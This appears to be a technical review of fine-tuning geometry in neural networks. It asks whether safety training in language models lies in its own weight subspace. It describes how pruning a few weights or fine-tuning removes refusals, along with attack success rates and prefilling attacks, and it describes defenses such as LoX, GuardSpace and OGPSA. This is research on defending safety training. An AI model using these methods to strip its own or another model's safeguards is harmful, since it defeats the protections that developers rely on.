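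Ideally A₂h₁ would be zero for every input of task 1. Zhang and Zhou found that this is usually impossible because each additional sample tended to add a new direction to the hidden states of RoBERTa-large, leaving no direction that the task never uses. They instead initialized the rows of A₂ in the directions along which the other tasks' hidden states vary least. Keeping A₂ fixed made task 2 harder to learn, so they let training change it, and it moved by no more than about 14%.

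They tested this on eight language-understanding tasks. With plain task arithmetic, the merged RoBERTa-large model's average score rose from 70.0 to 76.6, while the separate models' average barely changed, from 88.1 to 87.9. T5-large gained less, from 53.0 to 55.8, and its score on recognizing paraphrases fell from 44.9 to 28.9. Using the data helps on average, but a merged model still scores well below separate ones.

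### How orthogonal is orthogonal by chance?

For two independent random vectors with D entries, the cosine is about as often positive as negative, and its expected absolute value is approximately

√(2/(πD)).

This is about 0.8/√D, slightly below the typical size of 1/√n given earlier because it is a mean of absolute values rather than a root mean square. D should count only the weights that training could change, so the chance baseline is higher for a LoRA update to a few matrices than for an update to the whole model.

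In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) took seven versions of CLIP with the same architecture but different pretraining data and trained a separate LoRA on each version for each of eight image tasks. The LoRAs changed 24 matrices of 768 by 768, or about 14 million weights, so the expected absolute cosine by chance is 0.000212. Between LoRAs trained for the same task on different versions of CLIP, the average absolute cosine was 0.00134, which is about six times chance but still negligible for most purposes.

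LoRAs trained for the same task on the same version of CLIP, with only the random seed varied, had an average absolute cosine of 0.424, about 2,000 times chance but far below 1. Two updates that teach a model the same task from the same starting weights can therefore be 65 degrees apart. A cosine of 0.2 between two LoRA updates would not be small by this standard, since it is almost half the average between these repeated runs.

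The seed can affect an update's direction more than the training method does. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B on solutions to math problems. With the same seed, training on all solutions and training on only the correct ones gave updates with a cosine of 0.996. With different seeds, the same method gave updates with a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Yet the loss hardly rose along a straight line between the weights from two different-seed runs, increasing by 0.004 at the midpoint. They concluded that the two runs had found the same solution.

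Across seeds, the leading output directions of the updates had a cosine of 0.99, but the leading input directions had a cosine of 0.07 because LoRA's matrix A starts with random values. So a low cosine can come from random initialization and be weak evidence of what the model learned.

Watanabe and colleagues also tested whether their nearly orthogonal updates interfered. For each task, they added up the seven LoRAs and applied the sum, unchanged, to every version of CLIP. Average accuracy rose from 59.9% to 90.1%, 0.3 points below the average when each version used its own LoRA alone. When they left a version's own LoRA out of the sum, the other six raised its accuracy by 0.06 points.

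Another result in the same study counts against the idea that near-orthogonality prevented interference. Watanabe and colleagues trained a single LoRA on all seven versions at once, and it reached 89.3%. One direction can therefore work for all seven models, so each model is not sensitive only to directions that leave the others unaffected. The separate LoRAs may have had little effect on other versions partly because they were not trained to affect them. Watanabe and colleagues also say that low cosine similarity does not establish functional independence. Interference is easier to avoid in their case than when removing a disposition, where both updates apply to the same model and may affect its answers to the same questions.

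### Forcing updates to be orthogonal

If orthogonality prevented interference, then imposing it should help. The evidence is mixed.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, enforced orthogonality between LoRAs in SDXL, an image generator. They trained 30 LoRAs, each for one concept such as a particular object, and combined them in pairs to generate images showing both concepts. Their method randomly assigns each entry of a layer's output to at most one of the two LoRAs, so the inner product of their contributions is exactly zero. They compared it with adding the LoRAs unchanged and with dropout, which deletes entries at the same rate but lets the remaining ones overlap. The comparison with dropout separates the effect of orthogonality from the damage done by deleting half of each LoRA's output.

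Five people compared the images and decided each case by majority vote. They preferred simple addition to the orthogonal method in 81.3% of cases and to dropout in 84.0%. They preferred the orthogonal method to dropout in only 52.7%. The images from all three methods were also much alike on an automatic measure of content similarity. Zhang and colleagues concluded that orthogonality did not separate the meanings of the two concepts, and that people's preferences mostly reflected image quality.

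This experiment made the LoRAs' outputs orthogonal, not their weight updates, but it still illustrates the general problem. In the layer formula above, B₂A₂h₁ can be orthogonal to B₁A₁h₁ without being zero. The second LoRA then still changes the layer's output, and the following layers mix the two contributions.

Liu and colleagues got better results by acting during fine-tuning. Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty for each weight change ΔW,

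‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²,

which is zero when the columns of ΔW are orthogonal to each other and have length 1. The penalty applies within a single update and needs no data from other tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that it also pushes different tasks' updates toward right angles, because two matrices drawn independently and at random from those with orthonormal columns are nearly orthogonal. Fine-tuning does not draw matrices at random, but the measured cosines between task vectors did fall.

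OrthoReg improved both addition and negation in CLIP. In ViT-L/14, the largest model tested, it raised the average accuracy of the sum of eight task vectors from 84.1% to 88.2%. In ViT-B/32, negation reduced average target accuracy to 18.6% with OrthoReg and 25.1% without it, while control accuracy stayed at about 64%. The improvement was largest when only the attention layers had been fine-tuned. In ViT-L/14, target accuracy after negation was then 14.7% with OrthoReg and 24.9% without it, though control accuracy was one point lower with OrthoReg. In two of the three models, OrthoReg had little or no benefit for vectors from linearized fine-tuning, perhaps because they already interfered less.

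It is hard to say how much of this came from the angle, because the penalty also controls the length of the update, and a shorter update interferes less whatever its direction. Part of the apparent gain also reflects weaker separate models. Liu and colleagues report that with the penalty, the merged ViT-L/14 reached 100% of the separate models' accuracy, up from 89%, which would mean almost no interference. But the merged model's accuracy was 88.2%, so the separate models must have averaged roughly 88% too, whereas the figures without the penalty imply about 94%. The merged model's own accuracy did rise, but only by four points.

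Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, also found a benefit from orthogonality. They made small changes to finished LoRAs without retraining them, and the merged models became more accurate as the LoRAs became more orthogonal. Their full method, which also merges the sizes and directions of the updates separately, raised average accuracy in ViT-B/32 from 74.1% to 77.9%.

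These findings are consistent if orthogonalization mainly removes the interference that comes with clear overlap between task vectors. Several pairs of task vectors had noticeably high cosines before Liu and colleagues applied their penalty, so there was interference to remove. Once the inner product is close to zero, reducing it further does not remove changes that cancel across inputs, as in the two-weight example.

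### Measures of overlap

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure interference. *Model Merging* (2026) treats any interaction between tasks that hinders merging as interference, and notes that the field has no formal definition. Studies of overlap use at least five measures, and the same pair of updates can look close on one measure and far apart on another.

The cosine compares two whole updates and is the only one of the five measures with a sign. The sign matters when removing a disposition, because if the disposition's update has a negative cosine with a capability's update, subtracting it moves the model further in the capability's direction. But a single number for the whole model can hide differences between layers. Nikolich and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with a variant that multiplies the loss on each word by the probability the model gives that word, so that unlikely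 words count for less. The overall cosine between the two updates was 0.57, but it was close to 1 in some layers and well below 0.5 in others. A cosine needs two baselines: the value expected by chance, and the value for the same training repeated with a new seed.

**Principal angles** compare two subspaces, usually the leading singular directions of two weight changes. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only directions orthogonal to those already chosen. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases of the subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂.

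Nikolich and colleagues computed principal angles for the top ten output directions of each matrix. Between training on all solutions and training on only the correct ones, the median smallest angle was 7 degrees and the median largest was 36. Between ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the medians were 55 and 90 degrees. These angles should be compared with those between random subspaces of the same dimensions, because the smallest angle is a minimum over many pairs of vectors and will be smaller than the angle between two random vectors. For instance, two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their smallest principal angle is zero.

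**Energy kept after projection.** Ponkshe and colleagues project an update Δ onto the top k directions of a safety update and compute

‖PₖΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

where Pₖ is the projection and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. In a space of d dimensions, a random update keeps k/d of its energy on average. Ponkshe and colleagues use two controls. One takes the top directions of a random matrix. The other picks k singular directions at random from the real safety update, which tests whether its leading directions differ from the rest.

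Squaring a cosine makes the overlap look smaller. Nikolich and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.74 between the updates from ordinary fine-tuning and from a version that rewards correct solutions relative to other attempts at the same problem. Projecting one update onto the other's direction would keep about 55% of its energy, or squared length. They also report that the part left over has 67% of the update's full length. All three numbers correspond to an angle of about 42 degrees.

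**Mode subspace overlap.** To compare two updates, Ponkshe and colleagues keep enough leading directions from each to account for a chosen share of its energy. If this takes k₁ directions for one and k₂ for the other, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap between two subspaces is the average squared cosine of their principal angles. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger. Random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which can be large. For example, it is 0.24 for 400 directions from one update and 1,000 from the other in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

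This measure counts every direction in the subspace equally, whatever its singular value. As Ponkshe and colleagues define it, the measure also uses only the output side of each matrix. This can matter a lot, because the updates in Nikolich and colleagues' comparison of seeds agreed almost perfectly in their leading output direction but hardly at all in their leading input direction. Yet Zhang and Zhou try to prevent interference on the input side, by making A₂h₁ small.

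**Fisher-weighted overlap.** This measure brings in the data. For an input x and an output y, let g be the gradient of log p(y | x), the log-probability that the model assigns to y. The Fisher information F is the average of ggᵀ over a task's inputs and over outputs sampled from the model itself. For an update Δ, the overlap is therefore

ΔᵀFΔ = average of (Δ · g)².

The quadratic form ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, is zero only if Δ has zero inner product with the gradients of the model's log-probabilities. This is the non-interference condition applied to log-probabilities. For small updates, half of ΔᵀFΔ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's old and new output distributions, a standard measure of how much the probabilities have changed.

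In the linear examples, if the model's output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, F is the average of xxᵀ. The Fisher-weighted overlap is then 1 for the orthogonal pair that interfered and 0 for the pair with a cosine of 0.71 that did not, so it correctly indicates interference in both cases, unlike the cosine.

The overlap is much harder to compute for a large model, because F has as many rows and columns as the model has weights. Springer and colleagues treat each weight matrix separately and use a random projection to reduce its weights to 4,096 numbers. They estimate F from 100 safe answers, and they suspect the projection adds noise. The baseline is the overlap of a random update of the same length, which is ‖Δ‖² times the average diagonal entry of F. Doubling the update's length quadruples the overlap but doesn't change the other four measures.

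| Measure | What it compares | Has a sign | Uses the task's inputs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Two updates | Yes | No | √(2/(πD)), and a repeat with a new seed |
| Principal angles | Leading directions of two updates | No | No | Random subspaces of the same dimensions |
| Energy kept | An update and a subspace | No | No | k/d |
| Mode subspace overlap | Leading directions of two updates | No | No | max(k₁, k₂)/d |
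| Fisher-weighted overlap | An update and a task's inputs | No | Yes | A random update of the same length |

The Fisher-weighted overlap has no sign, so it shows how much an update changes the model's behavior on a task but not whether the change is an improvement. It also describes the model only near its starting weights. Störk found that in deep networks, forgetting predicted from the starting curvature had a correlation of only about 0.4 with actual forgetting. Averaging the curvature along the path from the old weights to the new ones gives the exact amount of forgetting, and one can estimate that average by measuring the old task's loss at a few points along the path. Anyone who can run the edited model can also skip the approximation and compare outputs directly, as the disentanglement error does.

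## Whether safety training has a subspace of its own

The idea of a safety subspace combines three claims. The first is that safety training has a low-rank effect, meaning that a few directions in each weight matrix account for it. The second is that later fine-tuning overwrites those directions, which would explain why models lose their safety so easily. The third is that the directions affect only safety, so a developer could protect or edit them without changing the model's capabilities. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

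### How few directions refusal needs

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Meta's Llama-2-chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for other tasks. They used one set of harmful requests with refusals and another of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss on each set, then picked out the weights with high estimates for the refusals but not for the ordinary answers.

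They also looked for the output directions that a layer uses most on refusals and on ordinary answers. For each set, they multiplied the layer's weight matrix by its input activations to get the outputs, then used SVD to find the leading directions. From the leading directions for refusals, they kept only the part orthogonal to the leading directions for ordinary answers.

The remaining parts made up less than 3% of the weights, or fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in a matrix. Without them, the model answered most harmful requests. In one case, the share of these requests it answered in ordinary use rose from 0 to 71%, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed at 58%.

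Wei and colleagues treated any average accuracy above 50% as reasonable, which is lenient. Three of the six tests offer two options and three offer four, so random guessing would average about 37.5%. A model that fell from 58% to 50% would lose about two-fifths of its margin over guessing.

The figures of 3% and 100 directions also exclude whatever refusal shares with other tasks, because the method sets the shared part aside first. When Wei and colleagues skipped that step and deleted the most important direction for refusals, accuracy dropped to 38%, no better than guessing. This makes sense, because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. Refusal overlapped less with other tasks in the MLP layers, which process each word separately, than in the attention layers, which combine information across words.

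In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train versions of Llama-2 7B on 22,500 to 65,600 examples of preferred and rejected answers, then applied SVD to the resulting change in each weight matrix. They added only the top few directions of the change back to the base model and measured the attack success rate, the share of 100 harmful requests to which the model gave an answer that a judge model rated maximally harmful. Three directions per matrix were enough to bring this rate to zero in most models, and six were enough in the model trained on the most data.

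The update as a whole was not low-rank. Its top ten directions held only 39% to 47% of its length, or 15% to 22% of its energy (squared length). Most of the change lay outside the few directions that were enough to produce refusals. The rest of the change may have had some other effect, such as altering the style of answers, or very little effect.

*TRACE* (2026) also reports that a low-rank patch can restore a model's safety even after fine-tuning has changed all of its weights. Because the patch is a LoRA update, this result shows only that a low-rank change is enough. Still, there is fairly strong evidence that a few directions are enough for refusals of plainly harmful requests.

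### Whether later fine-tuning overwrites them

To test whether fine-tuning damages these directions, Perin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Let Δₐ be the alignment update, Δ_f the later fine-tuning update, and Pₖ the projection onto the top k output directions of Δₐ. They compared

R_align = ‖PₖΔₐ‖ / ‖Δₐ‖

R_ft = ‖Pₖ(Δₐ + Δ_f)‖ / ‖Δₐ + Δ_f‖.

Perin and colleagues measured the share of the total change from the base model, by length, that lies in the safety directions. With k = 10, this share fell from 0.431 to 0.170 in the model aligned on the fewest examples, and from 0.387 to 0.218 in the one aligned on the most. The attack success rate rose from 0 to 53% for the first model and from 0 to 15% for the second. They concluded that fine-tuning degrades safety by counteracting the top directions.

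The correlation is based on four models, and some of the figures are inconsistent. For the model aligned on the fewest examples, the paper reports the attack success rate after math training as 33% in one place, 47% in another and 53% in a third.

A larger problem is that R_ft falls even if fine-tuning leaves the safety directions alone, because any change elsewhere makes the denominator larger. Suppose Δ_f points in a random direction and is L times as long as Δₐ. If the matrix has d output dimensions, then approximately

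R_ft² = (R_align² + L²k/d) / (1 + L²).

For the model aligned on the most data, with d = 4,096, choosing L = 1.5 makes the formula fit the measured value at k = 10. The other three values then follow without further adjustment:

| Directions (k) | Before fine-tuning | After, measured | After, if the update is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.219 |
| 100 | 0.610 | 0.369 | 0.362 |
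| 500 | 0.805 | 0.531 | 0.533 |
| 2,000 | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.790 |

The measurements are close to what we would expect if fine-tuning had only added unrelated change. The fine-tuning update is plausibly longer than the alignment update, since Perin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for the math training. Such dilution would also explain why the share fell less in models aligned on more data, whose alignment updates were presumably longer. A better test of overwriting would be to check whether the inner product of PₖΔₐ and Δ_f is clearly negative.

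Perin and colleagues also tried strengthening the safety directions before any further fine-tuning, by setting the weights to

W = W_base + Δₐ + αPₖΔₐ.

With k = 6 and α = 1.25, this multiplies the leading part of the alignment update by 2.25. In the model aligned on the most data, it reduced the attack success rate from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on openly harmful examples. Math training still worked, reaching 36.5% accuracy instead of 37.1%.

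The benefit was less reliable elsewhere. On a second harmful dataset, the average fell from 84% to 42%, but the three runs with strengthening gave 12%, 38% and 77%. The model aligned on the fewest examples did worse on that dataset with strengthening than without it. In Mistral 7B, strengthening lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca, another set of ordinary instructions, by only three percentage points.

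Strengthening the safety directions can help whether or not fine-tuning overwrites anything. Perin and colleagues plotted the attack success rate around the aligned model and found that the model sat in a narrow safe region. Strengthening moved it to a wide, flat one, where a shift of the same size no longer made it unsafe. Before any further training, the edit also lowered the model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the safety directions affected ordinary answers too.

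The best evidence against overwriting comes from an experiment in which it could not happen. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on examples from Alpaca:

| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
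| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The figures show the share of harmful requests that the model answered. Freezing weights helped after ten examples but hardly at all after a hundred, even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the existing safety mechanism. If so, the mechanism can remain in the weights while the model stops refusing.

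### Erased or displaced

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that fine-tuning displaces safety behavior without erasing it. They fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights on Dolly and computed the loss on each of 330 harmful examples before and after. The two sets of losses correlated at 0.85 to 0.995. The correlation was −0.004 to 0.55 on Dolly and −0.47 to 0.86 on tests of coding, medicine and reading comprehension. They also changed the weights in small steps and compared how the loss curved before and after fine-tuning. In one Llama model, the curvature pattern differed by 1.5% for harmful examples and by 20% for general ones.

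However, these correlations are weak evidence about refusal. A correlation measures whether the same examples still have relatively high losses, and a drop shared by all of them doesn't affect it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the losses on harmful examples had a correlation of 0.995, yet LoRA fine-tuning had raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 1.4% to 25.5%. The correlation also tends to be high when a dataset's examples differ greatly in loss before fine-tuning, because those differences outweigh the changes from fine-tuning.

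The more useful evidence is how easily the refusals came back. Bach and colleagues adjusted the LoRA weights to raise the loss on harmful examples, while allowing the loss on ordinary examples to rise by at most 0.1. The step they used is approximately

H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on ordinary ones. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the step in directions where ordinary performance is sensitive. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 3.0% of harmful requests, and its score on GSM8K rose from 72.4% to 76.5%, slightly above the 75.2% it had before fine-tuning.

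But the restored model was less safe than the original. When the researchers forced its answer to begin with a few non-refusing words, it gave a harmful answer 63.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the original and 78.4% for the fine-tuned model. By this measure, the method recovered about half of the lost safety. It may have reactivated part of the old mechanism or taught the model a new, shallower one. The freezing experiment is better evidence for displacement because the most important safety weights were certainly still present in that experiment.

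### Adding back part of the safety update

If safety has directions of its own, adding them back should restore refusals without harming other abilities. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports this result. It defines a safety vector δ as the weights of an aligned model minus those of a copy that no longer refuses. However, adding all of δ to a fine-tuned model restores some safety but can badly damage its performance on the task it has learned.

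They therefore add only a projection of δ. To choose the directions, they run the aligned model on 128 harmful requests with refusals and apply SVD to each layer's outputs, which they first standardize. If σᵢ is the i-th singular value, its share of the energy is

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²).

They keep enough directions to account for a chosen fraction of the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. They therefore keep more directions when a matrix's energy is spread out than when a few directions dominate.

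In Llama 3.1 8B, adding part of δ worked much better than adding all of it. After fine-tuning on questions from Yahoo Answers, the model sorted 63% of them into the right category but refused 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard set. A method that adds the whole safety vector reduced accuracy to 25% and raised refusals to 33%. When only the projected part was added, accuracy was 64% and the model refused every harmful request.

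Zhou and colleagues also tested capabilities more directly, by training Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. The training raised the model's refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98%, but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 81.7 to 35.0 and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68.3 to 20.0. When they instead added only the projected part of the same update to the original model, the refusal rate again reached 98%, and the two scores were 81.9 and 68.5.

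This is good evidence that much of the damage from safety training is avoidable. Zhou and colleagues go further and conclude that the low-rank safety subspace is isolated from general capabilities. Their proof comes close to assuming this conclusion, because it assumes that the part of the update that suppresses capabilities doesn't affect safety and so won't appear among the leading directions. The subspace also isn't always small. With the entropy fraction set to 0.9, the shares of directions kept in two matrices of the same attention layer differed by more than 30 percentage points.

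Nor does the result distinguish erasure from displacement. Adding the safety directions back could restore refusals in either case.

### Testing whether the directions are specific to safety

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety training has its own subspace in five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For all five, they built candidate subspaces from the top singular directions of the alignment update. For the two Llama models, they also did this with the update from narrower safety tuning.

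They fine-tuned the aligned models separately on 20,000 math problems and on harmful question-and-answer pairs, then projected each update onto the candidate safety subspace. A subspace with a given share of the directions kept about the same share of the update's energy, whether the update was useful or harmful. Random subspaces of the same size kept just as much, so harmful updates were not concentrated in the candidate safety subspace.

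The effect on behavior was less uniform. The table shows results after keeping a quarter of the directions. "Random" means a random quarter of the alignment update's own directions. Harmfulness is a judge model's average rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to AdvBench.

| Model | Math: aligned | Random | Top | Full update | Harm: aligned | Random | Top | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
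| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

In the two smallest models, the top directions clearly strengthened both kinds of learning. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that any update in these directions has a large effect, and that the directions are not specific to safety.

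The larger models fit this account less well. In Llama 2 7B, the top quarter of directions produced 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter. The top quarter also produced 40% of the full gain in math accuracy, compared with 30% for a random quarter, but that gap is only one point of accuracy. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the top directions increased harmfulness more than random ones but did not improve math more. The math gains in these models are too small for a firm conclusion, but the top directions may be somewhat more relevant to harmful behavior than to math.

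**Removal of the subspace.** Next they fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update in the candidate subspace. They report that math accuracy and harmfulness fell together as they removed more directions. Removing the top directions hurt math more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

The table for this experiment doesn't match that description. Its caption labels the projection "parallel", which means keeping the subspace, and the scores rise with the share of directions. In Qwen-2.5 3B, harmfulness rises from 1.49 with 1% of the directions to 1.83 with 99%. The aligned model scores 1.47 and the fully fine-tuned one scores 1.99. Removing more of the update should have moved the scores toward the aligned model instead. Some math scores also differ between the main text and the appendix.

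The table therefore appears to report the results of keeping the subspace, and the evidence about removing it is in the paper's plots. The two effects still grow together in the table. With half the directions in the same model, math accuracy is 0.65, partway through its rise from 0.61 to 0.73, and harmfulness is 1.69.

**Overlap of updates.** They then tested whether some other set of directions might be specific to safety by measuring how much the leading output directions of different updates overlap. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should share it, since both change safety. In the aligned models, however, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the models with narrower safety tuning, the safety and math updates overlapped most. All pairs overlapped more than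 expected by chance.

**Overlap of activations.** Finally, they compared hidden states from 5,000 math problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The leading directions of all three overlapped more than expected by chance, but the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped no more with each other than with the math problems. Replacing the math problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals gave similar results.

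Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the findings on weights. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B and 3B, the projections left general knowledge scores almost unchanged, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts. When they projected one layer at a time in the 1.5B model, they found no layer where safety could be separated from learning. The weight experiments showed the same pattern in a Llama model that they had made safer with DPO.

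### How much the overlap tests rule out

Ponkshe and colleagues use a measure of overlap that ignores sign, so an update and its exact opposite overlap completely, even though one might add refusals and the other remove them. They use the reversed alignment update in their comparisons because it makes a model more harmful, but reversing the update cannot change the measured overlap.

The same problem affects activations. Suppose harmful prompts give the hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1), while harmless ones give (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the two subspaces overlap completely, yet the first coordinate separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly. Real models can be similar. Wei and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads in Llama-2-chat, and more than half of the classifiers distinguished harmful instructions from harmless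 ones with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers disabled refusal less selectively than removing the weights Wei and colleagues had isolated. A component can therefore carry information about harmfulness without causing refusals.

Steering experiments have also found single directions in activation space that turn refusal on and off. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this but dispute the stronger claim that a stable set of directions encodes only safety. A direction found in one model at one layer doesn't establish that stronger claim.

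The comparison of updates has another weakness. In the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates started from the same weights and used the same training method, while the alignment update started from the base model and came from the developer's much longer training. This difference alone could make the useful and harmful updates more similar to each other. It cannot explain why the math update overlapped most with the safety update in the safety-tuned models, because those two updates started from different weights.

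But the narrower safety tuning was not very effective. It reduced Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the developer's aligned version scored 1.74. In Llama 3.2 1B, it reduced the score from 4.13 to 3.41, compared with 2.80 for the aligned version. Since the update meant to isolate safety made the models only a little safer, its overlap with math training is weaker evidence against a separate safety subspace than it seems.

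Ponkshe and colleagues also tested only linear subspaces, and took their candidates directly from the singular directions of two kinds of update. Wei and colleagues instead used the layers' outputs and first removed whatever ordinary answers also relied on. Both studies found that the leading safety directions matter for other tasks too. Wei and colleagues found their critical regions in what remained after removing this shared part, but Ponkshe and colleagues did not test whether anything specific to safety remains at that point.

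The largest of the five models has 7 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that disentanglement improved with model size in CLIP, so a larger language model might separate safety from other abilities more cleanly, though nobody has shown this.

### Methods that succeed with projections

Several methods that use projections to preserve safety have good reported results. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardSpace, which splits the original weights into parts that matter more and less for safety. It freezes the more safety-relevant part and initializes LoRA from the other. It also restricts the LoRA update to avoid changing safe outputs on harmful prompts. Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K with GuardSpace had an average harmful score of 3.6% and math accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 14.4%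 and 26.0% for the best earlier method. Both methods constrain the update, so these figures don't show how the constraint affects math accuracy relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such a restriction works in one layer. Let the columns of X be the inputs that harmful prompts send to the layer. SVD finds the input directions in which X varies least, and Π projects onto them. Replacing each weight change ΔW with ΔWΠ then gives

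ΔWΠX ≈ 0,

so the layer's outputs on those prompts stay almost the same. This is a version of the non-interference condition, applied to refusals as the thing to protect.

A restriction of this kind needs some input directions that harmful prompts barely use and that the new task can use instead, but it doesn't require safety to have weight directions of its own. Ponkshe and colleagues projected the output side of each matrix without looking at the inputs, so their negative result doesn't imply that GuardSpace will fail. Their finding about activations does suggest a drawback, because a math problem that produces much the same inputs as a harmful prompt leaves the update few directions to use. Springer and colleagues also argue that an update can start orthogonal to the directions that matter for safety and still drift into them, so the protection may not last.

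OGPSA, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, uses projection for the opposite purpose, to protect capabilities while a model learns safety. It computes the gradients of the loss on small sets of general examples, such as one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for these gradients, each safety gradient g becomes

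g − U(Uᵀg).

A small step along the result leaves the general losses unchanged to first order. Of all directions with this property, this one reduces the safety loss fastest, because the part removed from g was orthogonal to all of them.

Sun and colleagues found that, with DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, OGPSA improved both safety and factual accuracy compared with ordinary training. The score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 44.8 to 63.6 with ordinary training and to 72.6 with OGPSA. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 1.6% with ordinary training but stayed at 3.4% with OGPSA. With supervised fine-tuning, OGPSA scored slightly lower than ordinary training on StrongReject (87.4 versus 90.5) but higher on IFEval, a test of instruction following (63.0 versus 57.3).

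Their summary figure makes the benefit look larger than it is. They average the percentage change from the original model on ten tests, and report that OGPSA raised the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% when supervised fine-tuning preceded DPO. About 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, where the model scored 0.5% without OGPSA and 3.0% with it. That 2.5-point difference has a large effect on the average because the original model scored only 3.3%.

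OGPSA's success is evidence that the safety gradients overlap with the reference gradients, not that safety has a separate subspace. The method worked with only two reference gradients, in a model with about 7 billion weights. If the safety gradients had been orthogonal to both, the projection would have had no effect.

Two comparisons from the same study support this reading. Restricting safety training to LoRA did not protect capabilities. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the IFEval score fell to 29.4 with LoRA, compared with 51.9 when all the weights could change, so a low-rank safety update can still damage capabilities a lot. When Sun and colleagues computed the capability directions once and never updated them, accuracy on SimpleQA fell to 1.5%, no better than without the projection, because the directions to avoid had changed during training.

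GuardSpace and OGPSA are compatible with what Ponkshe and colleagues found, but another result is harder to reconcile with it. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that filtering an update through the alignment directions must reduce harmfulness and usefulness at similar rates. Safe LoRA, an earlier method, applies such a filter by projecting a LoRA update onto the alignment directions wherever the two differ too much. In Bach and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Safe LoRA reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 25.5% to 11.0%, while the loss on Dolly, which fine-tuning had lowered from 1.9 to 1.2, rose only to 1.3. The filter therefore removed about 60% of the added harm but only roughly a seventh of the improvement in Dolly loss.

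The training data may explain the difference. Dolly consists of ordinary instructions, so the loss of refusals was a side effect, and staying closer to the aligned model may be enough to prevent much of it. Ponkshe and colleagues used a mixture that directly trained the model to produce both harmful answers and math, and a filter that cannot separate the two will weaken both.

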